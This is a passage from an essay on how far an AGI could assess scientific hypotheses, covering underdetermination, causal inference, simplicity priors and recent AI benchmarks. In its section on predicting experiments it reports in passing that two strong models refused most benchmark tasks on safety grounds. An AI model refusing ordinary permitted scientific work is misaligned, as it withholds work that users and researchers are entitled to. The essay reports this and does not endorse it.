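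Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discussed these constraints in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, but accepts that cells and animals grow at their own speed and that some fields, such as particle physics, lack data that only new equipment can provide. His optimism rests largely on better experiments and measurements. For example, he notes that clinical trials are often slow because the drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect is much quicker to test.

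Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on the constraints. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that where mistakes are dangerous, developers can learn from the real world only gradually. Driverless car companies, for example, had to start with a few cars, improve them, and expand as evidence of safety accumulated. Putting a million untested cars on the road would have shown sooner how often they crash, but it would have been too dangerous.

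Some sceptics conclude that superhuman intelligence would be of little use. They argue that people in the Bronze Age failed to make steel because they lacked iron mines, trade networks and hot enough furnaces, not because they weren't clever enough. Likewise, Max Planck could not have discovered quantum theory if he had been born among Neolithic hunter-gatherers. Science advances as people use existing tools to build better ones, which takes time and materials, and whoever controls the materials may not want to hand them over.

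The examples are convincing, but the conclusion is much too strong. Science needs more than intelligence, but more intelligence would help to design the next tool and choose the most informative experiments. An AGI could also run many experiments in parallel. It would eventually run into practical limits, such as how fast factories can build equipment and cells can divide, but science today is far from those limits.

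Some experiments would be informative but unethical, such as giving lead to randomly chosen babies to study lead poisoning. An AGI would have to rely on indirect evidence instead, such as what happened when countries banned leaded petrol at different times. This evidence can be strong, but random assignment is often the clearest way to separate cause from coincidence.

### Evidence about the past

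Nobody can run an experiment on events from 1808, so if Chabot's diary had not survived, his authorship of the sketchbook would have remained a good hypothesis without clear confirmation. Philosophers of science disagree about how often historians, geologists and palaeontologists should expect to find the evidence they need.

In papers from the early 2000s, Carol Cleland argued that past events usually leave many separate traces, and that a small fraction of them is often enough to show what happened. When a baseball breaks a window, glass scatters across the floor, the ball rolls under a chair, and a neighbour hears the crash. Someone who wanted to hide the accident completely would have to deal with all of these. Her main scientific example is the asteroid that struck the Earth 66 million years ago, which left a thin layer of the metal iridium around the world, along with grains of quartz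 that only an enormous shock could have deformed. Chabot's journey also left several independent traces, including the merchant's diary, the letters and his own account.

Derek Turner replied, in a 2005 paper and his 2007 book *Making Prehistory*, that nature destroys traces all the time. Soft tissue rots, rivers wear away rock, and the movement of the Earth's plates drags old sea floor into the mantle. Well-tested theories about these processes often give scientists reason to think that the evidence they want no longer exists. A physicist can create new particles in an accelerator to study how they behave, but a palaeontologist can't create new dinosaurs to see what they looked like.

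One of Turner's examples was the colour of dinosaurs, which he thought we would probably never know. In 2010 palaeontologists reported that some fossil feathers still contained melanosomes, the tiny structures that hold pigment. They compared the shapes of these melanosomes with those in living birds, and concluded that a small dinosaur called *Sinosauropteryx* had a tail striped reddish-brown and white. Turner discussed his mistake in a 2016 paper, *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*.

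An AGI would probably find many more ways to read old evidence, but some events may leave no readable trace. Cleland's argument works best for large or unusual events, and most events are neither. Most of the thousands of people who made the journey to Lake Superior in Chabot's day left no diary, and probably nothing now shows what a particular canoeist ate on a given day.

The known laws of physics suggest that nature never completely erases information, but that information may still be impossible to recover. Sunlight that bounced off a street in Rome on the day Julius Caesar died, and escaped into space, carried away a detailed picture of the street. That light is now more than 2,000 light years away and still travelling outwards at the speed of light, so no spacecraft that leaves the Earth today could catch up with it.

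## What if several hypotheses fit all the evidence?

Even if no evidence were ever lost, an assessor could read all of it and still have several hypotheses left. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, a shopper spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. If the shopper buys at least one of each, anyone who knows this can rule out six oranges, but four combinations still fit, from one orange and eight apples to four oranges and two apples. Looking in the bag would show which combination is right, though no amount of thought about the total could. Underdetermination is therefore a limit in principle only when no further evidence could decide between the remaining hypotheses.

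Philosophers use the word "underdetermination" for two problems. The first is that when a prediction fails, we sometimes can't tell which assumption is wrong. The second is that rival theories sometimes fit all the same observations.

### When a prediction fails

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that physicists can never test a hypothesis on its own. To get a prediction from it, they have to add assumptions about their instruments and everything else that might affect the result. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but physicists can't tell which by logic alone.

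Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, and they suspected that an unknown eighth planet was the cause. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where it would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, so astronomers proposed another planet, which they named Vulcan. But Vulcan doesn't exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit.

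Bayes' rule gives an assessor a way to share out the blame. Suppose an astronomer is 95% sure of Newton's theory and 60% sure that there is no eighth planet, and treats these as independent. The probability that both are true is 57%, and the strange path of Uranus rules that combination out. Three others remain:

- Newton is right and there is another planet: 38%
- Newton is wrong and there is no other planet: 3%
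- Newton is wrong and there is another planet: 2%

If the observation is equally probable on all three, their probabilities stay in the same proportions. The probability of Newton's theory falls slightly, to 38/43, or about 88%, and the probability that there is no eighth planet falls much further, to 3/43, or about 7%.

Somebody who reasoned like this about Mercury would have expected to find Vulcan, and the reasoning would have been sound. So Duhem's problem only slightly weakens the evidence reading if the assessor has sensible priors. Astronomers could also test the assumption about planets separately, with telescopes, so they didn't have to depend on those priors for long.

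The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, and sees none there, could decide that they are hallucinating.

Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, replies that this confuses what is possible with what is reasonable. A scientist can always protect a theory by dropping the assumptions that linked it to a failed prediction. But those assumptions usually helped to produce successful predictions too, so dropping them removes much of the theory's support. Laudan also distinguishes two claims. The first is that every well-supported theory has at least one rival with equal support. The second is that all its rivals have equal support, which would mean that the evidence supports a flat Earth as strongly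 as a round one. He finds no good argument for the second claim and leaves the first open.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Quine counted the rules of good reasoning among the beliefs that people can revise, so nobody can refute him just by appealing to those rules. That seems correct, but it isn't a reason to adopt rules that make hallucination the best explanation for a missing house. Quine's remaining point is that an assessor has to start from some standards that evidence alone can't justify. The no-free-lunch results lead to much the same conclusion.

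### Rivals that make the same predictions

The more modest claim, that a good theory can have an equally good rival, has real examples. Newton believed that the universe as a whole was at rest. His laws make exactly the same predictions if the universe is drifting in one direction at any constant speed. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this a standard example in 1980.

In 1991 Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that such ties are less secure than they look. Scientists keep inventing instruments, which changes what counts as observable. The colour of dinosaurs, for example, once seemed impossible to discover. Scientists also keep revising the background assumptions they use to derive predictions. Two theories that make the same predictions today may therefore make different ones in fifty years. Laudan and Leplin added that theories with identical predictions needn't have identical support.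 One may follow from a more general theory that has plenty of other evidence behind it.

Their opponents reply that a theory is in doubt if it always has *some* equal rival, even if the rival changes from one decade to the next. Some have tried to show that it always does by giving recipes for making rivals. One recipe is to take any theory and suppose that the world obeys it only when somebody is looking. But this casts the same doubt on the belief that the fridge still exists when the kitchen is empty. An AGI could give such rivals a very low prior and set them aside, as people do.

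John Worrall argues in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* that theories which agree on everything observable must also agree on much of what they claim about the unobservable, so they may not be real rivals. His argument works well for Newton's universe, where a physicist can decline to say how fast the universe as a whole is drifting, but badly for rival causal claims, because people need to know which is true before they act.

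### What an intervention can settle

Suppose a survey finds that people who exercise regularly are more often in a good mood, and that good sleepers do better on both counts. Call exercise X, sleep Y and mood Z. At least three causal stories would account for this:

- X→Y→Z: exercise improves sleep, and sleep improves mood.
- X←Y←Z: a good mood improves sleep, and good sleepers have the energy to exercise.
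- X←Y→Z: sleep improves both.

Suppose half of people sleep well. Among good sleepers, 80% exercise and 80% are in a good mood. Among bad sleepers, both figures are 20%. Within each group, exercise and mood are unrelated. Then 68% of those who exercise are in a good mood, compared with 32% of those who don't.

All three stories can produce exactly these figures. The probability of any combination of exercise, sleep and mood can take three forms, one for each story:

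P(x) × P(y given x) × P(z given y)
= P(z) × P(y given z) × P(x given y)
= P(y) × P(x given y) × P(z given y)

The three lines are always equal, by the definition of conditional probability, so a survey of a billion people would fit all three stories equally well.

Passive data can rule out a fourth story, X→Y←Z, in which exercise and mood each affect sleep and have no other connection. Exercise and mood would then be unrelated in the population as a whole, but related among people who sleep equally well. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gives a quick test for which causal diagrams such data can't distinguish. If there are no hidden variables, two diagrams are equivalent when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same pairs of unlinked causes pointing to the same effects.

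An experiment on Y separates the three stories. Researchers choose volunteers at random, give half of them quiet, dark bedrooms for a month, and keep waking up the rest. Chance now determines who sleeps well, so exercise and mood no longer influence it. If the manipulation works perfectly, the stories predict these results:

| | Exercise regularly (good sleepers / bad sleepers) | In a good mood (good sleepers / bad sleepers) |
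|---|---|---|
| X→Y→Z | 50% / 50% | 80% / 20% |
| X←Y←Z | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% |
| X←Y→Z | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% |

With differences this large, an experiment on a few dozen volunteers could show which diagram is right, even though a billion survey forms could not. An AGI that only read surveys couldn't tell either, however clever it was, unless it knew more about how the variables work. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (Eberhardt, 2013) gives an example. Passive data are enough to identify the right diagram if all the effects are linear, the random variation doesn't follow a bell curve and there are no hidden common causes.

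Hidden causes make experiments harder to interpret too. Suppose exercise affects sleep and sleep affects mood, and researchers want to know whether exercise *also* affects mood directly. Suppose also that one unmeasured factor influences both exercise and mood, and another influences both sleep and mood. Eberhardt constructs two such models, one with the direct effect and one without it. Both predict the same survey data and the same results for every experiment that controls a single variable, though an experiment that controls exercise and sleep together would distinguish them. In a further model, the direct effect is real but depends on the hidden factors so that it cancels out on average. Researchers could not detect it by experimenting on exercise, sleep and mood without first finding and measuring the hidden factors. Eberhardt accepts that such cases may be rare, but they show that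 randomised trials can't settle every causal question without assumptions.

Reading every published study would not always make up for this. Mayo-Wilson proves in *The Problem of Piecemeal Induction* that when separate studies measure different but overlapping sets of variables, very different causal theories can fit all of them, even with unlimited and perfectly reliable data. For example, suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either one turns the lamp on or off. One team records the position of the top switch and the state of the lamp once a day, another does the same with the bottom switch, and a third records only the two switches. If people leave each switch up or down at random, all three teams will find no relationship, and their combined results will fit a lamp that comes on by chance. A single team that recorded all three things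 would see the pattern within a week or two. An AGI with the whole literature in memory might therefore contribute most by pointing out which study nobody had done.

### When no experiment would help

Physicists can use quantum mechanics to calculate where an electron is likely to hit a screen after it meets a barrier with two slits, but they disagree about what happens on the way. In the pilot-wave interpretation, which David Bohm published in 1952, the electron always has an exact position and a wave steers it. In the many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to Hugh Everett in 1957, the electron hits every place it could hit, each in a different branch of the universe. Both interpretations give the same probability for each place, however an experimenter moves the slits or speeds up the electron, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1.

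Experiments can help settle some disputes about quantum mechanics. Collapse theories hold that the wave occasionally shrinks to one place spontaneously. This should produce faint radiation, and an underground experiment in Italy has ruled out one simple version. In 1985 David Deutsch, who supports many worlds, described a test that would use an artificial mind running on a quantum computer. The mind would observe a particle and record that it had seen one definite result, and the operators would then reverse the process. If the observation had made the wave collapse, the reversal would fail in a way they could detect. An AGI could thus provide evidence by being part of the apparatus. But the pilot-wave interpretation predicts the same outcome as many worlds, so this test could not distinguish between them.

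For the shape of the universe, a theorem establishes the tie. Manchak (2008), in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?*, proved that in general relativity nearly every possible universe has a different counterpart that no observer inside it could rule out. The reason is that observers can see only events whose light has had time to reach them. Manchak (2025), in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It*, explains the proof without the technical details:

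1. Take any universe, A, in which there is no place and time from which an observer could see everything.
2. Choose an endless list of viewpoints in A such that whatever anyone in A could ever see, at least one of these viewpoints takes it in.
3. Make infinitely many copies of A, and assign the first viewpoint to the first copy, the second to the third copy, and so on, leaving every other copy as a spare.
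4. Join each copy to the next with a wormhole, a shortcut between distant regions, and always put it where the assigned viewpoint can't see it.
5. The result is a single universe, B, which differs from A but contains a perfect duplicate of every view in A.

Nobody in A could ever tell that they were not in B, even if every possible observer, past and future, pooled their data. Somebody in B might be able to tell that they were not in A, because they might come across a wormhole. The only universes without a counterpart like B are those in which one observer could see everything, and they all permit a kind of time travel. Assuming that the laws of physics are the same everywhere doesn't help, because B obeys the same local laws as A.

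An obvious objection is that B is absurdly contrived. Fano and Cinti (2021) argue in *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene! Against the Observational Indistinguishability of Spacetimes* that obeying the right laws at each point isn't enough to make a universe physically reasonable, and they propose a further condition that universes like B fail. Manchak says that no observation could justify conditions on the universe as a whole. An assessor can reasonably think B very improbable, but that opinion has to come from its prior. The claim that there are no wormholes anywhere could therefore be true even though no evidence would ever prove it.

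### Hypotheses that nobody has thought of

Examples like B come from a small area of physics, and most scientists can ignore them. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that there is a more common danger. Scientists choose the best of the theories they have thought of, but he argues that in the past the same evidence repeatedly supported another theory just as well, one that nobody had thought of yet, and that this is probably true now too.

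Sample (2015), in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, retells one of Stanford's cases. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the eggs and sperm and carry the parent's features to the child. Seven years later Francis Galton suggested that the hereditary material passes from generation to generation without coming from the rest of the body at all. On his view, parent and child resemble each other because both developed from this material. Galton's idea is much closer to modern genetics. On Stanford's account, it had never occurred to Darwin, and it puzzled him when he met it.

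P. D. Magnus objects that the history often fits Stanford's argument less neatly. Physicists had new data by the time they gave up Newton's theory for Einstein's, so earlier physicists did not face two equally good options. Juha Saatsi asks why it should matter that one scientist missed an idea if the scientific community found it. Stanford replies that whatever held earlier scientists back, something similar is probably holding back today's. Stanford's argument is strongest for deep theories about things nobody can observe directly, and it gives much less reason to doubt that a virus causes influenza.

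An AGI could spend the equivalent of centuries looking for alternatives to a single theory, and it wouldn't need to protect a reputation built on that theory. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that AI systems can find ideas that generations of specialists missed. But unlike Solomonoff's predictor, an AGI couldn't consider every computable explanation. It would also have learned much of what it knows from human writing, and could have picked up human blind spots in the process. If thousands of copies of one system did most of the world's science, they might all overlook the same idea, whereas rival groups of people sometimes make different mistakes.

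An AGI could set aside some probability for theories it hasn't thought of. But it would have difficulty updating that probability, because nobody can work out what an unknown theory predicts. Suppose it gives its best theory a prior of 50%, leaves the other 50% for "something else", and then observes something that its theory gave a 90% chance. The theory's probability should fall to 47% if the unknown alternative made the observation certain, but rise to 100% if the alternative made it impossible. The AGI could estimate a figure in between from how often similar theories have survived in the past, which is essentially Stanford's method. That estimate would be defensible, but much rougher than one based on comparing two known theories.

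### Can language models list the rivals?

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find every hypothesis that fits some data, using puzzles small enough for an ordinary program to list them all. In one puzzle, the model sees a grid from above, with stacks of blocks on some squares, and has to propose how high each stack might be. With three stacks of up to three blocks each, 27 arrangements fit. In another, the model is given the effects of disturbing individual parts of a small network and has to propose causal diagrams that would explain them. In the third, it has to propose logical rules that connect parents' traits to a trait in their offspring.

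The model makes as many proposals as there are hypotheses on the list. Chen and colleagues measure validity, the share of proposals that fit the data, and recovery, the share of the list that the model finds. On the smaller block and network puzzles, the best models scored close to 100% on both. The researchers then gave three of them longer lists. Every proposal was still valid, but recovery fell:

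| | Causal diagrams (160 fit) | Block stacks (125 fit) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 65% |
| Grok-4 | 58% | 79% |

These results are worse than they may look, because picking one of the 160 diagrams at random 160 times, with repeats allowed, would find about 63% of them on average. The models gave correct answers but kept repeating the same ones.

The rule puzzles were harder. At the top level, the best model, GPT-5, found only 48% of the rules. In a separate comparison on these puzzles, none of the seven models found any valid rule with more than three logical operations. When Chen and colleagues told the models how complicated each proposal should be, Grok-4 found 17% of the complicated rules, but three models, including GPT-5, did worse overall. Tripling the number of proposals didn't reliably help either. On real data about six yeast genes, GPT-5 and Grok-4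 found every hypothesis that fitted, while three other models found none.

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best systems of late 2026 are far more capable, so the figures are weak evidence of what AI can do now. A model that can write and run code could also avoid the problem by producing the list as the researchers did. But that works only when somebody has already specified what kinds of hypothesis to consider, and Stanford's examples involve ideas that nobody had included.

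### Simplicity

When rivals fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. It isn't obvious why they should, or even which one is simpler. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show the difficulty. In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and somebody first observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. "All emeralds are grue" seems contrived because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But if a language had basic words for "grue" and for its opposite, "bleen", which swaps the two colours, its speakers would need to mention a date to define "green".

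The same thing happens with Solomonoff's weights, which depend on the length of each program and therefore on the programming language. If theory A takes 100 bits to write in one language and theory B takes 110, A gets 2^10, or 1,024, times as much weight as B. In another language, A might take 112 bits and B 105, and B would get 128 times as much weight as A.

The disagreement is limited, because for any two general-purpose languages, someone can write a program that translates one into the other. If the translator is c bits long, switching languages can't lengthen the shortest program for anything by more than about c bits, and c is the same for every theory and every set of data.

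This is reassuring when A and B make different predictions. Evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of a million in favour of B would leave users of both languages more than 99% sure of B. But if A and B make the same predictions, the likelihood ratio is always 1, so users of one language will keep favouring A by 1,024 to 1 and users of the other B by 128 to 1. For a pair like many worlds and the pilot wave, the choice of language could permanently determine which hypothesis a user favours.

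An AGI could choose a language in which the theories that have worked best so far are short, then favour the hypothesis that is shortest in that language. This is sensible, and physicists do something similar when they favour a theory that looks like their earlier successes. But it assumes that the parts of the world nobody can check resemble the parts that people have checked. Because the hypotheses all lead to the same predictions, the choice between them matters only to somebody who wants to know which is true.

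### How sure is sure enough?

An assessor left with several hypotheses could simply report their probabilities. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to do more, because they also accept and reject hypotheses. Since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner held that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

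The argument is easy to put into numbers. If wrongly accepting a hypothesis costs A and wrongly rejecting it costs R, accepting it has the lower expected cost when:

probability of the hypothesis > A / (A + R)

If selling a poisonous drug would be 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the manufacturer should sell the drug only when the probability that it is safe is above 99.9%. If selling faulty buckles is three times as bad as scrapping good ones, a 75% probability that the buckles are sound is enough. So if the evidence makes it 95% probable that the drug is safe and 95% probable that the buckles are sound, the manufacturer should sell the buckles and hold back the drug. No amount of evidence about drugs or buckles would reveal the numbers 999 and 3, because they depend on how much somebody cares about each outcome.

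Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept hypotheses themselves. A scientist who tests a batch of vaccine may not know whether it will go to children or to animals, and no single standard of acceptance would be right for every use. Rudner had anticipated this answer, and thought that anyone who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%. Jeffrey denied this, because being 95% confident of something isn't the same as accepting a further claim about one's confidence.

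Jeffrey seems right about that, but his scientist still has to make smaller decisions before reaching the final figure. A pathologist who looks at a blurred slide of a rat's liver has to record a tumour or no tumour, and which mistake is worse may depend on what the study is for. An AGI could do better than people here by recording a 60% chance of a tumour on that slide, doing the same for thousands of others, and carrying all the uncertainty through to the final figure. But it would still have to decide when to stop looking for errors and rival hypotheses, and that depends partly on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

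Jeffrey's reply therefore defends most of the evidence reading, but not the version on which every hypothesis has one correct probability. When rival hypotheses make the same predictions, an AGI could say so, identify any experiment that would separate them, and give the probabilities that follow from each reasonable prior. The truth reading has no similar defence, because in Manchak's universe A nobody could ever establish that B was false. The human-comparison reading is unaffected, because people have no better way of choosing between such hypotheses.

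## How well do AI systems assess hypotheses now?

Researchers can already measure how well AI systems do some parts of hypothesis assessment. In late 2026, these systems do best when a program or a quick experiment can show whether an answer is right. They do much worse when they have to judge an idea on paper or predict the result of an experiment that takes weeks in a laboratory.

### Judging research proposals

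A research proposal rests on hypotheses about what its experiments would show and how useful the results would be. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models could tell which of two proposals an experienced researcher preferred. All the proposals were in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. The test worked like this:

1. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions.
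2. Ten AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals to which one researcher, feeling strongly confident, had given scores at least two points apart.
5. Each AI model then had to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

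The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, a guesser would often score anywhere between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 did only narrowly better than chance, and no other model was detectably better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*) with three newer models. Although they were better at mathematics, they were no better at this task, with two scoring near chance and one below it.

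An AI system can agree with experts and still be wrong, though. When Baig and colleagues compared the researchers' scores from before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With discussion and strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%, and the 77% applies only to pairs that one researcher thought were far apart.

Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and the researchers are equally good at spotting it and make their mistakes independently, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time (0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13 ≈ 0.77). A judge who was never wrong would then score only 87%, and Fable 5's 60% would mean that it was right about 64% of the time. But ten researchers in one small field probably share some of their mistakes, and a model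 loses marks for being right where they are all wrong.

For some pairs there may be no right answer. Recordings of the discussions showed that 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. Another 21% came from giving different weights to a project's importance, novelty and chance of success. Evidence could settle the factual disagreements, but not how much weight novelty should get. A further 17% came from misreading the proposal.

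The models' poor scores don't look like a limit in principle, since people given the same text did better. Some of the causes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, or about three more correct answers. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more before answering.

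### Learning from results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided the problem of fallible experts by scoring researchers on what their experiments achieved. Its eight tasks, such as choosing the data to train a language model on, come from AI development. The AI system under test describes an experiment in words, and a second AI system writes the code, runs it on a single AI chip and reports the result. The first system then decides what to conclude and what to try next, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time.

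Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 human experts, who worked under the same rules with the same AI assistant to write the code. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt was the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less chip time, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% interval for the chip-time ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end puts Claude slightly ahead of the experts.

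By this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, ignoring chip time, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. So most of the recent gain has been in reaching a good result sooner, which matters a lot when computing is expensive but less for judging how good the answer can get.

The 2.3 figure and TASTE's 60% aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and some of the models were different. Still, the contrast suggests that models are better at revising an idea after seeing a result than at judging one on paper. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback, but feedback in many sciences is much slower. A model that needs ten experiments to find a good method can run them on a chip in two days, but ten clinical trials might take thirty years.

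### An attack that experts had missed

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way for a computer to check who sent a message. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and the US government was considering it as a standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, which was some evidence for the hypothesis that no attack was much faster than the known ones.

That hypothesis was false. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice if they could find it efficiently, but did not know whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found that way. Mythos Preview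 found one. This cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but much weaker than their designers had thought. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

The researcher who ran the project was not an expert on lattices and gave mostly practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another kept pursuing it, found a way to make it work, and eventually persuaded the first.

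Mythos Preview made a similar mistake about AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic. Anthropic asked the model to improve on the best known attacks on weakened versions of AES, which cryptographers often study. The model replied at first that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. It abandoned that assessment only because the researcher kept insisting, and within days it had found an attack on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The attack is between 200 and 800 times as fast as the previous best, though still far too slow to use.

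The AES attack took much more work to check than the HAWK attack. Anthropic could run the HAWK attack from beginning to end and see that it worked. The AES attack requires about 2^105 encrypted messages, so nobody will ever run it. Two researchers, neither a cryptographer, spent nearly a month checking the argument before they were confident it was correct, although the model had found it in a week.

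A single success is weak evidence about how often such searches succeed. The Hacker News (2026) gives results from CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. Five models each broke 65% to 86% of the schemes in its easier tier and 6 to 12 full-strength schemes in the harder one. Breaking a scheme shows that it is insecure, but failing to break it shows much less, because a better attack may exist. In formal learning theory, "this scheme is secure" is therefore refutable but not verifiable. This makes an AI reviewer much more useful for rejecting weak ciphers than for certifying strong ones.

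### Predicting what an experiment will show

A good way to test how well an AI system assesses hypotheses is to ask it to predict an experiment's result. Early results were encouraging. In BrainBench, a test published by Luo and colleagues in 2024, language models and neuroscientists tried to pick the real abstract of a paper from two versions, one with altered results. The models were right about 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%.

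Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments with more than 100,000 American participants. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to answer as various Americans would. The correlation between the simulated effects and the real ones was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, and this equalled or beat human forecasters. Both tests suited language models, which learn from vast amounts of writing by people about what they think, but from little about what an untried enzyme will do.

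Experiments in natural science have been harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%. The best models did slightly better than the experts, but neither group was right often enough to replace experiments.

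The experts could tell which of their predictions were likely to be right. Sehwag and colleagues asked both the experts and the models to rate how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. If a laboratory skipped the experiments rated most predictable and relied on the predictions instead, it would be wrong about one time in five using its experts and about four times in five using a model.

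If the description of an experiment does not contain enough information to predict the result, an assessor should report that, and the experts often did. The models were about as accurate as the experts, but they could not tell which of their answers the evidence supported. For the evidence reading of the question, this failure matters more than the accuracy scores. It can't be a limit in principle, because people could often tell when the evidence was insufficient. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have improved.

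By November 2026, the tests let models do much more than give a single answer. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents up to eight hours and a graphics chip. The agents could search the web and run simulations, but they were not allowed to look up the answers. Each agent had to rank a set of experiments by their results, for example 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product they yielded. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0. If the true order of five reactions is A, B, C, D, E, the ranking C, B, A, E, D would score 0.5.

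The best agent averaged 0.478 on the 100 public tasks. The other 16 tasks used unpublished experiments, so no agent could have seen the results, and 12 of the 13 agents did significantly better than random on them. These results clearly show some knowledge of chemistry and biology, but not enough to make the agents reliable. However, the score on the public tasks partly reflects how Tu and colleagues chose them. They avoided comparisons that followed an obvious trend, and used a model's trial scores to help select tasks of a suitable difficulty. Two of the strongest models also refused most of the tasks on safety grounds.

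The agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. The agents shared rules of thumb that were often wrong, such as expecting a result to keep rising as some property increases. Asking several models and trusting the majority would therefore help less than asking several people whose mistakes were unrelated. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) had already found that leading models from different companies share many weaknesses.

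More computing didn't help either. One model took nearly five times as long at its highest setting as at its medium one, with no improvement in its score. Agents that ran simulations often calculated something easy to compute that did not determine the result. Better judgement about what to calculate would help with that, but even a perfect assessor might score below 1, because laboratory measurements contain random error and a written description may leave out something that affects the outcome. Nobody knows what the highest achievable score is.

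*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a field they might be expected to know well. The models predicted how each of 288 changes proposed by AI systems would affect the score of a program that did something like identify dog breeds or estimate taxi fares. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction of the effect right 82% of the time and accounted for about half of the variation in the results. That share ranged from 94% for detecting abusive comments to 39% for identifying dog breeds.

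Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change moved the score by two units, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2. But a good forecaster with incomplete information should also underestimate large changes. The wettest day of the year is nearly always wetter than the forecast, because part of what made it so wet was unforeseeable. It is more useful to start from the prediction. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one unit, the published figures imply that the score moved by about 0.8 units on average, so its predictions were slightly too large, if anything.

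Even imperfect predictions can save a lot of work. Suppose a researcher has many ideas but time to try only one. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would, on average, improve on the average idea by about 70% as much as the best idea would. The researcher would still have to run the experiment to find out whether the idea worked.

### Doing the whole study

POPPER, a system that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, tests hypotheses by trying to prove them false. Given the hypothesis that a gene controls some immune response, it predicts something measurable that should follow if the hypothesis is true, tests that prediction on existing data, and repeats with new predictions until the combined evidence is strong enough or it runs out of tests. On complex biological hypotheses it performed about as well as human scientists in a tenth of the time. Its statistics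 limit the rate of false alarms, but only if each prediction bears on the hypothesis, which a language model has to judge.

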